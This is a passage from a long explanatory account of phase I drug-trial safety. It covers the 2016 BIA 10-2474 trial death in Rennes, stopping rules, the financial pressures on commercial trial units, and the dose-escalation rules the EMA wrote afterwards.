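Some trials already restrict their models in this way. *Practical implementation of the partial ordering continual reassessment method* describes a trial of two cancer drugs, M1774 and niraparib, in which the model proposed each step within limits. The team couldn't more than double the dose of M1774 or increase more than one element of the treatment at a time. If anyone in the current cohort had a dose-limiting toxicity, the team couldn't increase the dose of either drug. That last limit would have stopped the three-curve model from raising the dose in the earlier example. The European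 Medicines Agency has a similar rule for review time. A protocol may let the committee take longer over its review, but shortening the review requires a formal amendment.

The compromise has a drawback, which mostly affects people outside the trial. If a committee holds back needlessly at one in ten increases, 34 percent of trials with four increases would have at least one needless hold. If the dose can be raised later, the hold adds some time and a few more patients to the trial. But if the hold is final, the drug may go into larger trials at a dose too low to work, and patients there will have the side effects without the benefit. The argument for holding back is therefore stronger with healthy volunteers, who lose nothing medically from a lower dose, than with cancer patients who have run out of other treatments.

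The more cautious choice isn't always obvious. When AGILE reached its highest dose without any toxicity, the committee could test six more patients at that dose or close the first phase and recommend the dose for the next. More testing would have exposed more people before the larger phase began, but it might have protected those who came later. The statisticians worked out the model's recommended dose for every possible result in another cohort. That dose would have been lower only if all four patients on the drug had toxicities and neither of the two on standard care did. The committee thought this unlikely and recommended the highest dose for the next phase.

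A one-way rule also gives the team a reason to set the ceiling high, or to raise it partway through, because the team can't exceed it later. Gulfstream similarly reset its stall warning because the warning was spoiling test runs. Ewings and colleagues would avoid changing the target or the overdose limit after the first analysis, since that amounts to changing the aim of the trial. If the team thinks a change is essential, they want the design recalibrated and tested again before anyone decides on a higher dose.

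## The BIA 10-2474 trial in Rennes

In January 2016 a healthy volunteer died in a phase I trial in Rennes, and five others went to hospital. They had been taking BIA 10-2474, a drug that blocks an enzyme called FAAH. The enzyme breaks down anandamide, a natural substance similar to the active compounds in cannabis, so blocking it makes anandamide build up. The sponsor, a Portuguese company called Bial, hired Biotrial, a French CRO, which ran the trial at its own clinic with its own doctors as investigators.

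The health minister ordered an inquiry by IGAS, the French government's social affairs inspectorate. In *Enquête sur des incidents graves survenus dans le cadre de la réalisation*, inspectors d'Autume and Duhamel (2016) criticised two steps in particular. The first was raising the repeated dose from 20 to 50 mg. The second was giving the other volunteers their next dose the morning after one had gone to hospital, which Biotrial's staff did having hardly made a deliberate decision to continue. The inspectors concluded that the trial's protocol complied with the rules and usual practice but hadn't protected the volunteers well enough.

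### From 20 to 50 milligrams

The trial began in July 2015 with single doses. These ranged from 0.25 to 100 mg across eight cohorts, each with six people on the drug and two on placebo. Twelve more people took 40 mg twice, once on an empty stomach and once after a fatty breakfast. From October, new cohorts of eight were assigned one dose a day for ten days, at 2.5, 5, 10, 20 and finally 50 mg.

Nobody had a serious adverse event before the last cohort. Some volunteers on 10 mg a day had headaches or disturbed vision, but these passed, and nobody on 20 mg had them. The inspectors accepted that this was no reason to suspend the trial, but thought the investigator should have monitored the volunteers' nervous systems more closely from then on.

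Under the protocol, the sponsor and the investigator decided on each increase together, using the safety data and whatever blood levels they had. When they chose 50 mg, they had no blood levels from the 20 mg cohort, and the protocol explicitly let them go ahead without these. They did have the results from the 10 mg cohort. Someone who takes a drug every day usually still has some of yesterday's dose in the blood, and at 10 mg this build-up multiplied the exposure by about 1.7. If the same held at 50 mg:

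50 mg × 1.7 = 85 mg

A volunteer on 50 mg a day should therefore have had about the same exposure as someone who took a single dose of 85 mg. Six people had already taken a single dose of 100 mg without notable problems.

The argument is reasonable, but it leaves little room for error. If the build-up factor at 50 mg had been just over 2, exposure would have exceeded anything the trial had tested. The argument also uses the effect of a single dose to predict the effect of ten doses. Bial had described the drug's effects on the enzyme, and on anandamide in the brain, as depending on how long people took it as well as on the dose.

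D'Autume and Duhamel were also concerned about the size of the step. Each earlier increase had doubled the repeated dose, but this one multiplied it by 2.5. They would have expected the steps to shrink as the doses rose. A dose of probably less than 5 or 10 mg was enough to block the enzyme completely. The inspectors accepted that it was legitimate to look for a safety margin above the effective dose, but questioned why the protocol planned to go up to 100 mg.

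After the accident, the French medicines regulator, ANSM, set up a temporary committee of experts. According to the inspectors, the committee agreed with outside scientists who had criticised the lack of sentinels and the intervals between cohorts. The committee also thought that from around 40 mg the drug might have built up faster than expected, perhaps to a toxic level, and that the available blood data couldn't rule this out. Bial's experts disagreed, and the inspectors couldn't settle the dispute. The company's experts considered the differences between volunteers' blood levels ordinary and thought doses below 100 mg were safe enough, given how well people had tolerated the single doses.

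If the committee was right about the threshold, blood levels from the 20 mg cohort might well have looked normal. An intermediate cohort at 30 or 40 mg would have been more likely to reveal the problem, if someone had checked its blood levels before the next step, as the committee in the APC148 trial did.

Sentinels would have helped less than critics suggest. The trial used them only in its first cohort, where two people took the drug or placebo 24 hours before the rest. In the 50 mg cohort, no one fell ill until the fifth day, so a sentinel dosed 24 hours ahead would have spared the others one dose at most.

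Two outside bodies could have questioned the dose steps before the trial began, but neither did. ANSM approved the protocol in June 2015. Its staff had used an outdated assessment form; the current version included a check of the intervals between doses and between cohorts. The ethics committee asked to approve the volunteers' information sheets for the later parts of the trial once the doses were known. Biotrial, answering for Bial, declined because the schedule was "très serrée" (very tight). Of the 72 drug protocols this committee had handled in three years, 55 came from Biotrial, and the inspectors worried that this familiarity could make it less vigilant. The committee's website had directed would-be volunteers to the company.

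### Four volunteers out of eight

The protocol's stop criteria depended on the distinction between severe and serious events. A severe event kept a volunteer from their usual activities and needed treatment. A serious event was fatal or life-threatening, or led to lasting disability or a hospital stay. An overnight admission after brief numbness would therefore be serious even if the numbness was mild.

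Bial and Biotrial had to suspend the dose escalation if at least four members of a cohort had severe drug-related events of the same kind. For abnormal laboratory results, vital signs or electrocardiograms, the threshold was six, which was everyone in a cohort who received the drug.

The protocol set no threshold for serious events, so a single death wouldn't have met any of the criteria for suspending escalation. But it described these as minimum criteria, and the sponsor and investigator could suspend escalation for other safety reasons. d'Autume and Duhamel found other protocols that set the threshold for severe events at a third of the cohort instead of half. At least one protocol for a drug of the same type suspended escalation after a serious event.

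The rule counted everybody in the cohort, including the two on placebo, but it counted only events related to the drug. Unless a doctor who didn't know the treatment codes wrongly blamed the drug for a placebo recipient's symptoms, four of the six people on the drug had to be affected. If each of them independently has a probability *p* of a severe reaction:

chance of meeting the rule = 15p⁴(1 − p)² + 6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶

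The last column shows the chance if three affected people had been enough, which is a third of eight, rounded up.

| True rate of severe reactions | At least four of six | At least three of six |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 20% | 2% | 10% |
| 30% | 7% | 26% |
| 50% | 34% | 66% |
| 70% | 74% | 93% |

The rule would have halted escalation about 7 percent of the time at a dose that caused severe reactions in 30 percent of people. At a dose that caused them in half of people, it would still have let escalation continue about two times out of three. These figures overstate how often the rule would halt escalation, because they assume that all the reactions are of the same kind. The European Medicines Agency's current criterion of two severe reactions would halt escalation 58 percent of the time at the dose that affects 30 percent of people.

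The criteria also applied only to the move to the next dose level. In a trial with repeated doses, whether volunteers should take that day's dose can be reconsidered every morning. The protocol had no criterion for suspending doses within a cohort or for stopping the trial. The investigator and the sponsor could do either at any time, but if they didn't, the next dose was given at 08:00 without anyone having to approve it. A flight crew likewise continues a test point until somebody calls it off.

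Biotrial's chronology, which the inspectors printed with their findings, shows how late the rule would have applied in this cohort. The fourth volunteer with neurological problems went to hospital on the afternoon of 13 January. By then, the volunteers still at the clinic would have been due three more doses than the first man had taken. Even if doctors had classed all four cases as severe, drug-related and of the same kind, the rule would only have suspended the move to a higher dose.

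### The night of 10 January

On Sunday 10 January the volunteers took their fifth dose of 50 mg. One of them felt unwell that morning, but his symptoms were ordinary and soon passed. He slept in the afternoon, and when he woke at about 18:30 the other volunteers alerted the staff. The duty doctor found alarming signs and consulted the investigator on call, who asked for a second examination half an hour later and then discussed the case with another colleague.

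The hospital measured the man's consciousness on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 15 for a fully alert person down to 3.

| Time | At Biotrial | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 20:23 | The duty doctor requests a transfer | |
| 20:40 | The doctor who will give the next morning's doses hears about it | |
| 21:28 | | The man arrives |
| About 22:00 | The duty doctor refuses to take him back overnight | A doctor phones to ask whether he could return after a scan |
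| 05:12 | | Coma score 14 |
| 07:30 | | Staff call the junior neurologist back |
| 07:55 | The duty doctor hands over to the doctor giving the doses | |
| From 08:00 | The seven other volunteers receive their sixth dose | |
| About 09:00 | A doctor phones the hospital for news | Staff promise that somebody will call back |
| 09:56 | | Coma score 8 |
| 10:00 | Biotrial learns that he has had a massive stroke | A doctor phones |

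At about noon the principal investigator went to the intensive care unit, where a doctor suspected a form of brain damage that the drug could have caused. Biotrial then checked the treatment code and found that the man had been taking the drug. That afternoon, Biotrial and Bial agreed to suspend dosing. The man died on 17 January. Between 13 and 15 January the hospital admitted the other five people who had received the drug. According to the inspectors, four of them had serious neurological problems and the fifth had no symptoms.

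The duty doctor's letter to the hospital had described the symptoms as possibly related to the drug. He had also refused to take the man back because he didn't think the clinic could monitor him properly. Yet the doctor who gave the doses on Monday morning did so without news from the hospital and before the principal investigator had arrived.

When d'Autume and Duhamel asked why, team members said they had expected the man to come back and that the hospital hadn't called. One answer was "Personne ne s'est posé la question" ("Nobody asked themselves the question"). Biotrial had many written procedures, but none that the inspectors knew of covered the situation. The team gave the next dose at eight o'clock as a matter of routine. Go fever is a poor explanation, because there is no evidence that anybody weighed the risk and chose to continue.

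### Whether a phone call would have helped

The inspectors identified three major failings, all after the man went to hospital. First, Biotrial did not find out how he was or hold the next dose.

Biotrial rejected this in written replies to the inspectors' interim report, *Note d'étape* (2016). It argued that no law obliged an investigator to ask a hospital for news, and that the French code of medical ethics put the duty to inform on the hospital's doctors. After the call at 22:00, it had also expected the man back in the morning. The inspectors replied that the articles of the code Biotrial relied on didn't apply. In their view, an investigator's duty to protect volunteers meant seeking out the information.

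Biotrial also argued, more convincingly, that a call before 08:00 would have changed nothing because the stroke apparently happened after 09:00. The inspectors' case contains some hindsight. They cite the fall in the man's coma score from 14 to 8 as evidence that his condition worsened in the early morning, but those readings were almost five hours apart, and the second came nearly two hours after dosing began. At 08:00 nobody could have known about the score of 8, the stroke diagnosis or the illness of the other volunteers. Biotrial's doctors didn't yet know whether the man was on the drug or placebo, although the odds were three to one that he was on the drug, since six of the eight were.

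They did know that he had spent more than ten hours in hospital with symptoms their own colleague had linked to the drug. If they had called and got an answer, they would have learned that he had caused concern all night, that the junior neurologist was back on the case, and that staff had again asked for an urgent MRI scan.

None of this proved that the drug was responsible, but nobody had a harmless explanation either. Waiting two hours would probably have lost little data, since Biotrial's chronology lists no blood samples for that morning, and by 10:00 the company would have heard about the stroke.

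Telling staff to phone the hospital might not have been enough. When Biotrial called, the hospital told it to wait for a doctor to call back, and according to the company, confidentiality prevents hospital staff from discussing a patient with an unidentified caller. A rule against giving more doses until the hospital reported back would have worked better, because dosing would have stopped while Biotrial waited for an answer. d'Autume and Duhamel suggested that experts discuss whether trials should have written conditions for continuing as well as for stopping.

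It is unclear whether the sixth dose made anyone's illness worse. The other volunteers had already taken five doses, and one of those who fell ill told staff on 12 January that he had had symptoms since the 8th. Biotrial defended the Monday dose partly by saying that nobody else had shown similar problems, but the inspectors cited research suggesting that people in phase I trials tend to under-report side effects.

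Biotrial also argued in its replies that one purpose of the trial was to find the dose level at which poorly tolerated effects first appeared. That was true, but it should have counted against giving the dose, because a possible bad reaction was then a reason to pause and check whether the trial had found that level.

### The other volunteers and the regulator

Biotrial's second major failing was that it told the other volunteers nothing about the man before their next dose and didn't ask whether they still wanted to take part. The information sheet included a promise to tell them about any significant new information that might affect their willingness to continue.

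Biotrial replied that there was no such information at 08:00, and that no law required it to seek fresh consent after every adverse event. It also said that the volunteers slept in one room and couldn't have missed their companion leaving. It claimed that unverified news might have harmed them by leading them to leave the clinic and go without medical supervision.

The inspectors thought that Biotrial should have asked for consent again even if the man's condition had been stable. Their case is stronger, because volunteers who see somebody leave for hospital still need a doctor to tell them that the drug may be the cause and that they are free to refuse the next dose. The concern about people leaving was legitimate, but Biotrial could have asked them to stay for observation without taking the drug, as it did on Monday afternoon. Stéphane, a surviving volunteer aged 42, later asked why they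 had taken the drug for one more day when the first victim was already in hospital, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Essai clinique de Rennes une victime témoigne*.

The third major failing was the delay in telling ANSM. Bial and Biotrial suspended dosing on Monday 11 January, but Biotrial didn't formally declare the serious events until Thursday. French law gave sponsors up to seven days to report a fatal or life-threatening unexpected reaction, but required them to report without delay any new fact that might endanger participants.

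Biotrial had applied the seven-day reporting limit. It argued that Monday's suspension was only a precaution, since nobody had yet established a link with the drug, and that the danger to the other participants became clear only on Wednesday, when more of them fell ill. It added that, in ANSM's view, the timing of the report hadn't delayed any urgent safety measures. d'Autume and Duhamel answered that the link was already strongly suspected on Monday, and that a late report could have put people in trials of similar drugs at risk. They gave this failing less weight than the other two and acknowledged that the rules were vague. The contract between Bial and Biotrial hadn't made clear which of them should report what.

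Biotrial's defence on this third point weakens its defence on the first. If the company could suspend dosing on Monday afternoon as a precaution, without an established link to the drug, it could have done the same on Monday morning.

The inspectors also found that, after the suspension, Biotrial should have begun repeated, thorough neurological examinations of everyone left in the cohort. According to the medical files, only some participants had such an examination, and only occasionally. The inspectors held Bial responsible as well, for the choice of 50 mg and for the late report.

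The inspectors didn't recommend closing the clinic. They thought Biotrial's staff were competent but had failed to use that competence in an exceptional situation, and ANSM's own two inspections of the company in 2014 had been favourable. They wanted Biotrial to submit an action plan as a condition of keeping its licence. The plan was to include more training in monitoring volunteers and handling adverse events, and the authorities were to check it before the end of 2016.

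### The cause and the courts

In May 2016 the inspectors thought the drug had most likely built up in the body until it crossed a toxic threshold, but they didn't know how it did the damage. The drug might have blocked brain enzymes other than FAAH, the body might have converted it into something toxic, or the excess anandamide might have acted on some other system. An outside research centre that studied the drug after the accident found that it might bind to unintended targets. The inspectors ruled out a manufacturing fault and errors in how Biotrial stored or gave the drug.

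The Paris prosecutor reached a similar view the following month. He believed that the drug was to blame, though he didn't know the mechanism, and that animal tests at much higher doses had given no warning of such effects, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Essais cliniques de Rennes le patient décédé avait une pathologie endocrânienne occulte*. As its title indicates, the man who died also had a hidden condition inside his skull. This might help explain why he was the worst affected, but not why four other people fell ill. Stéphane accused Biotrial of concealing the truth about dogs that had died in the animal tests. Bial abandoned the trial and its commercial research on the drug, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Essai de Rennes fin de partie pour BIA 10-2474*.

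On 14 June 2016 the prosecutor opened a judicial investigation into involuntary homicide and involuntary injury, without naming a suspect. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Essai de Rennes ouverture d'une information judiciaire pour homicide involontaire* reports that the investigating judges had to determine whether criminal faults had definitely contributed to the death and injuries, or whether scientific hazard had caused them. This question was narrower than the one the inspectors faced. Biotrial may have failed in its duty by giving the sixth dose, but a criminal case over the death would need some other fault, because the man who died never took that dose.

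While the main investigation was still under way, the authorities opened a separate inquiry into the case of Patrick Ollive, a former gendarme who had been in the 10 mg cohort in November 2015. According to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Essai de Rennes nouvelle enquête judiciaire après un AVC*, a brain scan after the accident had shown signs of an older stroke. If the drug caused the stroke, the trial had injured someone before Bial and Biotrial chose the 50 mg dose. But a single stroke could easily have had another cause, and nobody had scanned the volunteers' brains before the dose went up.

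## Who pays a commercial phase I unit

Biotrial ran the Rennes trial for a fee. None of the French inspectors' three main criticisms of the company concerned a financial motive. But every commercial unit depends on sponsors for its income, which could affect how readily its staff stop a trial.

### What the sponsor buys

Sponsors and phase I units rarely publish their contracts, but SFBC International, an American contract research organization (CRO), had to describe its contracts to investors because it was publicly traded. Its annual report for 2005 (*Form 10-K*) covers four phase I clinics. The contract terms it describes are 20 years old and come from one company, so other contracts may differ.

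SFBC generally budgeted its early trials per participant or per sample tested. The sponsor paid part of the fee on signing and most of the rest in instalments as the work reached agreed milestones. SFBC finished most of these trials within 60 days of winning the contract, so it constantly needed new contracts. The sponsor could cancel with little or no notice, and a bad reaction to the drug was a likely reason. A sponsor that cancelled usually had to pay for the work already done and for winding the trial down. Under some contracts it also owed a termination fee or part of SFBC's lost profit.

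Many of the clinic's own costs stayed the same however many trials it ran. They included the building, the nurses, the managers and the physicians who served as investigators, whom the clinic kept on its staff. In 2005 the Miami clinic filled about 200 beds on an average night and took in about $58.7 million:

$58.7 million ÷ (200 beds × 365 nights) ≈ $800 per occupied bed per night

### Who bears the cost of a hold

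A safety review committee might put a cohort of eight on hold for a week after two bad headaches. If the volunteers stay in the clinic, the extra nights add to the cost of the trial. Some of SFBC's contracts let it renegotiate when a change in the work raised its costs, but otherwise it bore the overrun. If the volunteers go home, the clinic still pays its staff while the next milestone payment arrives late. Cancelling a trial at least triggers the contract's termination terms, so a long pause could cost the clinic more than a cancellation.

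Even so, idle beds alone are a weak reason to keep dosing. At $800 a night, eight beds for a week come to about $45,000, less than 0.1 percent of the Miami clinic's annual revenue. That probably overstates the loss, since the clinic had room for 675 beds for most of 2005 and wouldn't have needed these eight for another trial.

Losing a large client would cost SFBC far more than the idle week. Its ten largest clients provided about 40 percent of the whole company's $334.8 million in revenue, or roughly $13 million each on average, which is about 300 times the cost of that week.

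The hypothesis is that fees, idle beds and above all repeat business make stopping costly to the unit, whose staff see the volunteers every day and are best placed to stop. If it is true, a unit that depends heavily on a sponsor will stop later than a unit with a secure income, given the same protocol and the same symptoms. This could happen without anyone knowingly trading safety for money, because a doctor who can't tell whether a headache matters may find it easier to wait another day.

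Testing this would require comparing many units' decisions in similar cases, but most of the records are private. An editorial in The BMJ, quoted in *Phase I studies* (2015), called these trials a "secret realm".

### Reasons to stop anyway

Ken Getz, who studies drug development at Tufts University, argued in Florida Trend's *Aftermath of a Drug-Testing Firm* that contract research organizations (CROs) add a layer of oversight because they have no stake in whether the drug succeeds. This is an advantage over a sponsor testing its own product. But a CRO does have a stake in finishing the trial and in what the sponsor thinks of the CRO afterwards.

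The fees can also favour caution. SFBC's profit margins were generally higher on trials with more participants, longer stays or more tests. A committee that adds an intermediate dose or a longer observation period gives the unit more work to bill for, so the unit doesn't necessarily have a financial reason to oppose smaller steps, even though it has one to oppose ending a trial early.

Liability also gives a unit a financial reason to protect volunteers. SFBC tried to get its clients to cover claims for harm caused by their drugs, but these agreements generally didn't fully protect it against its own negligence. A unit with such agreements faces more financial risk if its staff ignore a warning than if a drug causes unexpected harm. A regulator may also halt the trial or, in France, threaten the unit's licence.

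Sponsors need data that regulators will accept. In December 2005 an FDA division recommended excluding one Miami study's data from the review of a generic drug, and the sponsor had to answer questions about the data. Sponsors also have good reason to find out whether a drug is dangerous before they pay for larger trials.

### SFBC's Miami clinic

In November 2005 Bloomberg Markets magazine accused the Miami clinic of endangering participants' health, partly by letting them join another company's trial at the same time. It also reported a conflict of interest in the clinic's ethics review. The second claim is better supported, because SFBC confirmed much of it in its annual report.

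In the United States, a trial's ethics committee is called an institutional review board, and some boards are businesses that charge for their reviews. One that reviewed Miami trials had belonged to the wife of an SFBC middle manager. The FDA had questioned this tie before SFBC bought the manager's previous company in 2003, but allowed it because his wife took no part in that company's business. SFBC's subsidiary in Fort Myers owned a second board, which also reviewed Miami trials. A third, which belonged to the wife of a marketing executive, approved an SFBC study 15 days after he joined the company.

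Lisa Krinsky, SFBC's former president, told Senate staff that sometimes the company chose the review board and sometimes the sponsor did (Senate Finance Committee, *Grassley Pursues Details of Patient Protections, Standards at Drug Testing Company*, 2006). SFBC could therefore give the work to a board whose owner was married to an SFBC employee. Even if the owner was kept out of the reviews, she still profited from the fees, so her board had a financial reason not to upset SFBC, whose trials it was supposed to be able to stop.

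That doesn't mean any board let a dangerous trial continue. Two law firms concluded in December 2005 that Bloomberg's allegations were largely unjustified, though SFBC's directors had chosen and hired the firms. But they criticised Gerald Seifer, SFBC's vice president of legal affairs, for how he had asked former participants to sign statements contradicting the article. Florida Trend reports that he raised his voice and asked about their immigration status. Bloomberg reported that an SFBC executive had threatened some participants with deportation. Volunteers who heard about this might have been reluctant to complain.

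SFBC's shares fell 68 percent within six weeks of the article, and Krinsky, Seifer and the chief executive all resigned by the end of the year. The Miami clinic earned 60 percent of its 2005 revenue in the first half and only 16 percent in the last quarter. Revenue had already dropped in the third quarter, before the article appeared, so damage to SFBC's reputation can't explain the whole decline. SFBC couldn't separate the article's effect from that of structural problems with the building.

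The clinic closed because county officials declared its building unsafe in May 2006 and ordered its demolition. By then the new chief executive had stopped giving new studies to the first board's apparent successor. The company also required its audit committee and full board of directors to approve any business with related parties. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later opened a formal investigation that covered such dealings, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PharmaNet to suffer formal SEC scrutiny* (2007).

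### How often volunteers come to harm

The best-known figures on harm come from a 2015 study led by Ezekiel Emanuel of the University of Pennsylvania. It covered 394 non-cancer phase I trials that Pfizer ran with healthy volunteers between 2004 and 2011. Of 11,028 participants, 0.31 percent had a serious adverse event, and none of these events was life-threatening. *Serious adverse events rare in healthy volunteers participating in Phase I trials*, in European Pharmaceutical Review, reports that about half of these events, such as dengue fever, were unrelated to the drug or the study procedures. Emanuel told Penn Today that the findings were "good support for the general safety of phase I trials".

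They are, at least for Pfizer. But Pfizer ran these trials at its own three clinics, so no outside contractor risked losing a client. The study therefore can't show whether fees delay decisions to stop.

It also can't rule out rare disasters. A dangerous drug may injure several people in the same cohort, as in Rennes, so the number of trials matters more than the number of participants. Even with no disasters in 394 trials, the true rate could be as high as 0.76 percent, or about one trial in 130, at 95 percent confidence. The upper limit is higher for smaller samples. *Safety of healthy subjects in first-in-human multiple-dose studies* (Jung, Braun and Wensing, 2020) analysed 12 trials at Bayer. If none had a disaster, the limit would be 22 percent. Barton, Cohen and Bush examined 65 trials at a commercial unit in the UK, for which the limit would be 4.5 percent. Cohen and Bush work for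 Fortrea, the company that runs the unit.

The 11,028 participants in Pfizer's trials were only 4,620 different people, nearly half of whom joined more than one trial. People who felt terrible in one trial are probably less likely to sign up for another, so the repeat volunteers may have been unusually resilient. *Advancing Ethics and Policy for Healthy‐Volunteer Research through a Model‐Organism Framework* adds that researchers know little about the cumulative risk of taking part in many trials.

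### Volunteers who keep quiet

Volunteers have financial incentives too. *How to Optimize Healthy Volunteer Screening and Enrolment in Clinical Trials* found that payment was their main motive, although more than half also considered other reasons important, such as helping research. Someone who needs the money has a reason to hide anything that might end their participation.

In a survey described by CenterWatch, three-quarters of experienced research participants admitted they had deceived researchers to avoid exclusion from a study. Thirty-two percent had concealed health problems and 28 percent had concealed prescribed medicines. These people weren't typical volunteers, and Stanford Medicine reports a rate of 3 to 25 percent among healthy participants more generally. The survey also mainly concerned deception to get into a study, which is different from concealing a symptom, such as a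 headache, after a dose.

*Ethical considerations around volunteer payments in a malaria human infection study* describes volunteers who had a financial reason not to report symptoms. Researchers in Kenya infected volunteers with malaria parasites and paid them a lump sum at the end, based on how many days they had stayed. Volunteers who developed malaria were treated and went home, so they received less money. One volunteer prayed that the parasites wouldn't cause malaria until the 21 days were over. Another said her companions told her to "persevere" and not report her symptoms because only a few days remained, but she reported them anyway.

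Concealment weakens any stop criterion that relies on reports. Suppose a drug causes a severe reaction in 30 percent of people, six people in a cohort take it, and dosing must stop after two severe reactions, as the European Medicines Agency expects. If some of those affected say nothing and staff don't notice, the chance of stopping falls quickly:

| Share of affected volunteers who keep quiet | Chance that the criterion stops dosing |
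|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| A quarter | 41% |
| Half | 22% |
| Three-quarters | 7% |

The calculation assumes that each volunteer decides separately. If they talk each other into waiting, as some tried to do in Kenya, a whole cohort might keep quiet.

Staff will notice many severe reactions even if the volunteer doesn't report them, and a volunteer can't hide an abnormal blood test. The Kenyan researchers thought that frequent examinations and blood tests would have made concealment impossible in their study. In Lab Manager's *When Research Participation Pays, Some People Lie*, the ethicist Emily Largent recommends using objective measurements instead of self-reports whenever possible. But headaches, nausea and blurred vision are hard to measure, and they may be the first signs of something worse.

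Honest volunteers can also distort the count of adverse events. In *Personality vulnerabilities and adverse event reporting in phase 1 clinical studies*, Skommer, Gunesh and Polasek (2024) argue from their experience as investigators that volunteers' personalities may affect which symptoms they report. A late report therefore isn't evidence that a volunteer was protecting their fee.

### What could make stopping cheaper

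Phase I trials in the UK came under statutory regulation only in 2004, according to *Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry conference 2022*. The UK medicines regulator has run a voluntary accreditation scheme for phase I units since 2008, with extra requirements for avoiding harm and handling medical emergencies. Accreditation may help a unit respond when someone collapses, but it doesn't change who pays for a hold. Inspectors can also miss a weakness that appears only in an unusual situation, as Biotrial's favourable inspections in 2014 suggest.

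A sponsor could agree in advance to pay the unit for time lost to a pause, though there is little public evidence that sponsors commonly do. SFBC's termination terms did part of this by compensating the company when a sponsor cancelled. At the Miami clinic's average of $800 a night, holding eight beds would cost the sponsor $6,400 a day, which is very little compared with the cost of developing a drug. A somewhat lower rate would keep the unit from profiting by dragging out the pause. The payment still wouldn't protect the unit from losing the sponsor's next contract.

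The same idea could apply to volunteers. If a volunteer has to stop taking the drug because of a symptom, the unit could still pay them for the whole planned stay, which would remove one reason to hide symptoms. Some volunteers might then invent a symptom to get full pay for less time, so the unit could require them to stay for observation to receive full pay.

Investigators can already suspend a trial without the sponsor's agreement, but that power doesn't protect a salaried investigator from an employer who is afraid of losing a client. An employment contract could state that the investigator may hold any dose, and that the unit may not cut their pay or dismiss them for doing so in good faith. Such a clause would help a doctor who wanted to stop but was afraid to, though not one who never thought of stopping, as may have happened in Rennes.

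## The rules on dose decisions written after Rennes

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) tightened its rules on early drug trials eighteen months after the Rennes accident. Its *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), which took effect on 1 February 2018, requires dosing to stop after a single serious reaction in a healthy volunteer. France had gone further in 2016 by requiring first-in-human trials to be suspended after any hospital admission. But neither the EMA nor France requires anyone independent of the sponsor and the investigator to take part in deciding on the next dose.

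### What the earlier rules allowed

EMA wrote its first guideline on these trials after a drug trial in London severely injured volunteers in 2006. It aimed the draft, *Guideline on requirements for first-in-man clinical trials* (2007), at an especially dangerous class of drugs. PharmaTimes' *Final FIH trial guideline drops controversial high-risk definition* (2007) reports that the final version didn't define a high-risk drug. Instead, it asked sponsors to identify risk factors and plan for them, which was closer to what the industry wanted. Much therefore depended on the sponsor's own view of its drug. At Rennes, Bial saw no need to limit how many people took the drug at once, and the French regulator, ANSM, didn't dispute Bial's assessment of the risk.

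The 2007 guidance covered the move to the next cohort, stopping rules and responsibility for dose decisions, according to Applied Clinical Trials, a trade magazine. But d'Autume and Duhamel found that the Rennes protocol broke no rule or recommendation then in force, so the guidance can't have been very strict on any of these points, and the protocol is a fair guide to what the old rules allowed.

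| Point | Allowed at Rennes | EMA guideline of 2017 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood levels from the last cohort | Not needed for an increase | Normally needed, but a reduced set is sometimes enough | Partly open |
| Stopping doses within a cohort | No criterion | Criterion required, including for repeated doses | Closed |
| Serious reactions | No threshold | One stops dosing | Closed once a doctor suspects the drug |
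| Severe reactions | Four in a cohort of eight, all of the same kind | Two in a cohort, of any kind | Closed |
| Telling the other volunteers | Promised, with no deadline | Before the next planned dose | Closed on paper |
| Independent member | None | Sponsor should consider one | Open |

When EMA announced the revision in *Revised guideline on first-in-human clinical trials*, it pointed to the growing complexity of trials, many of which now combine single doses, repeated doses and food tests in one protocol, as the Rennes trial did.

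### Before the next cohort

The protocol must state how much time will pass between cohorts and which data the reviewers need before they can approve the next dose. It must also define an "evaluable" participant, meaning one who has completed every planned visit up to the decision, and set a minimum number of evaluable participants if some may drop out. Reviewers must still consider data from anyone who left after at least one dose. Otherwise, if three people in a cohort of eight dropped out with bad headaches, reviewers could approve the next dose based on the other five. The reviewers' written conclusion must include a record of quality checks on the data, which should help catch missing adverse events like those UK inspectors found.

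EMA allows no delay for safety data but accepts a reduced set of blood levels "in some cases". A sponsor could therefore still try to justify what Bial and Biotrial did when they chose 50 mg without blood levels from the 20 mg cohort. EMA also expects the single doses to have covered the exposure that repeated doses will produce. The 50 mg dose would have met this expectation because its estimated exposure was below that of the highest single dose.

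Another part of the guideline would have been harder for Bial to satisfy. A sponsor setting the maximum exposure should consider the point at which the drug fully blocks its target and a higher dose can't be expected to add any benefit. The 50 mg dose at Rennes was probably well past that point, so Bial would have needed a good argument for it. But the guideline allows such an argument, so it might not have prevented the 50 mg cohort.

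### When dosing must stop

The EMA wants unambiguous stopping rules that halt dosing immediately, and each must state whether the halt is temporary or final. The protocol needs rules for a single participant, a cohort, dose increases, moving to the next part of the trial and ending the trial.

These rules would have prohibited giving the volunteers at Rennes their sixth dose, because one man was already in hospital with symptoms that the duty doctor had linked to the drug, which counts as a serious reaction. Biotrial's staff would have had to stop dosing even if they expected him back in the morning and hadn't phoned the hospital. The guideline's biggest improvement is that dosing now stops by default after such a reaction.

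A doctor still has to decide whether the drug caused the event. If a volunteer collapses at 07:30 and nobody has judged the cause by 08:00, EMA's minimum criteria don't clearly forbid the next dose. In France, ANSM's *Décision du 22/05/2023* leaves the investigator to assess how serious each event is and whether the drug may have caused it. A sponsor could close this gap with a rule that unexplained events count as drug reactions until somebody shows otherwise.

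EMA also asks sponsors to consider stopping criteria based on moderate reactions, including several in one person. The protocol should generally also set an exposure limit, which reviewers must compare with the highest individual result. Suppose the limit is 100 units, five volunteers reach 70 and the sixth reaches 120. The average is 78, but the rule applies because the sixth volunteer is over the limit.

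A sponsor that wants to restart outside the conditions written beforehand must amend the protocol. The amendment must justify the proposed dose and the decision to continue, and describe any extra monitoring. Sponsors and investigators can therefore restart on their own authority only in circumstances they foresaw.

All this can produce a long list of rules. Coates, Täubel and Lorch (2018) warned that if the rules become as complex as the trials, regulators and investigators will struggle to apply them, and offered templates. Their concern is reasonable, since the person applying them may be a duty doctor on a Sunday night.

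### Telling volunteers and regulators

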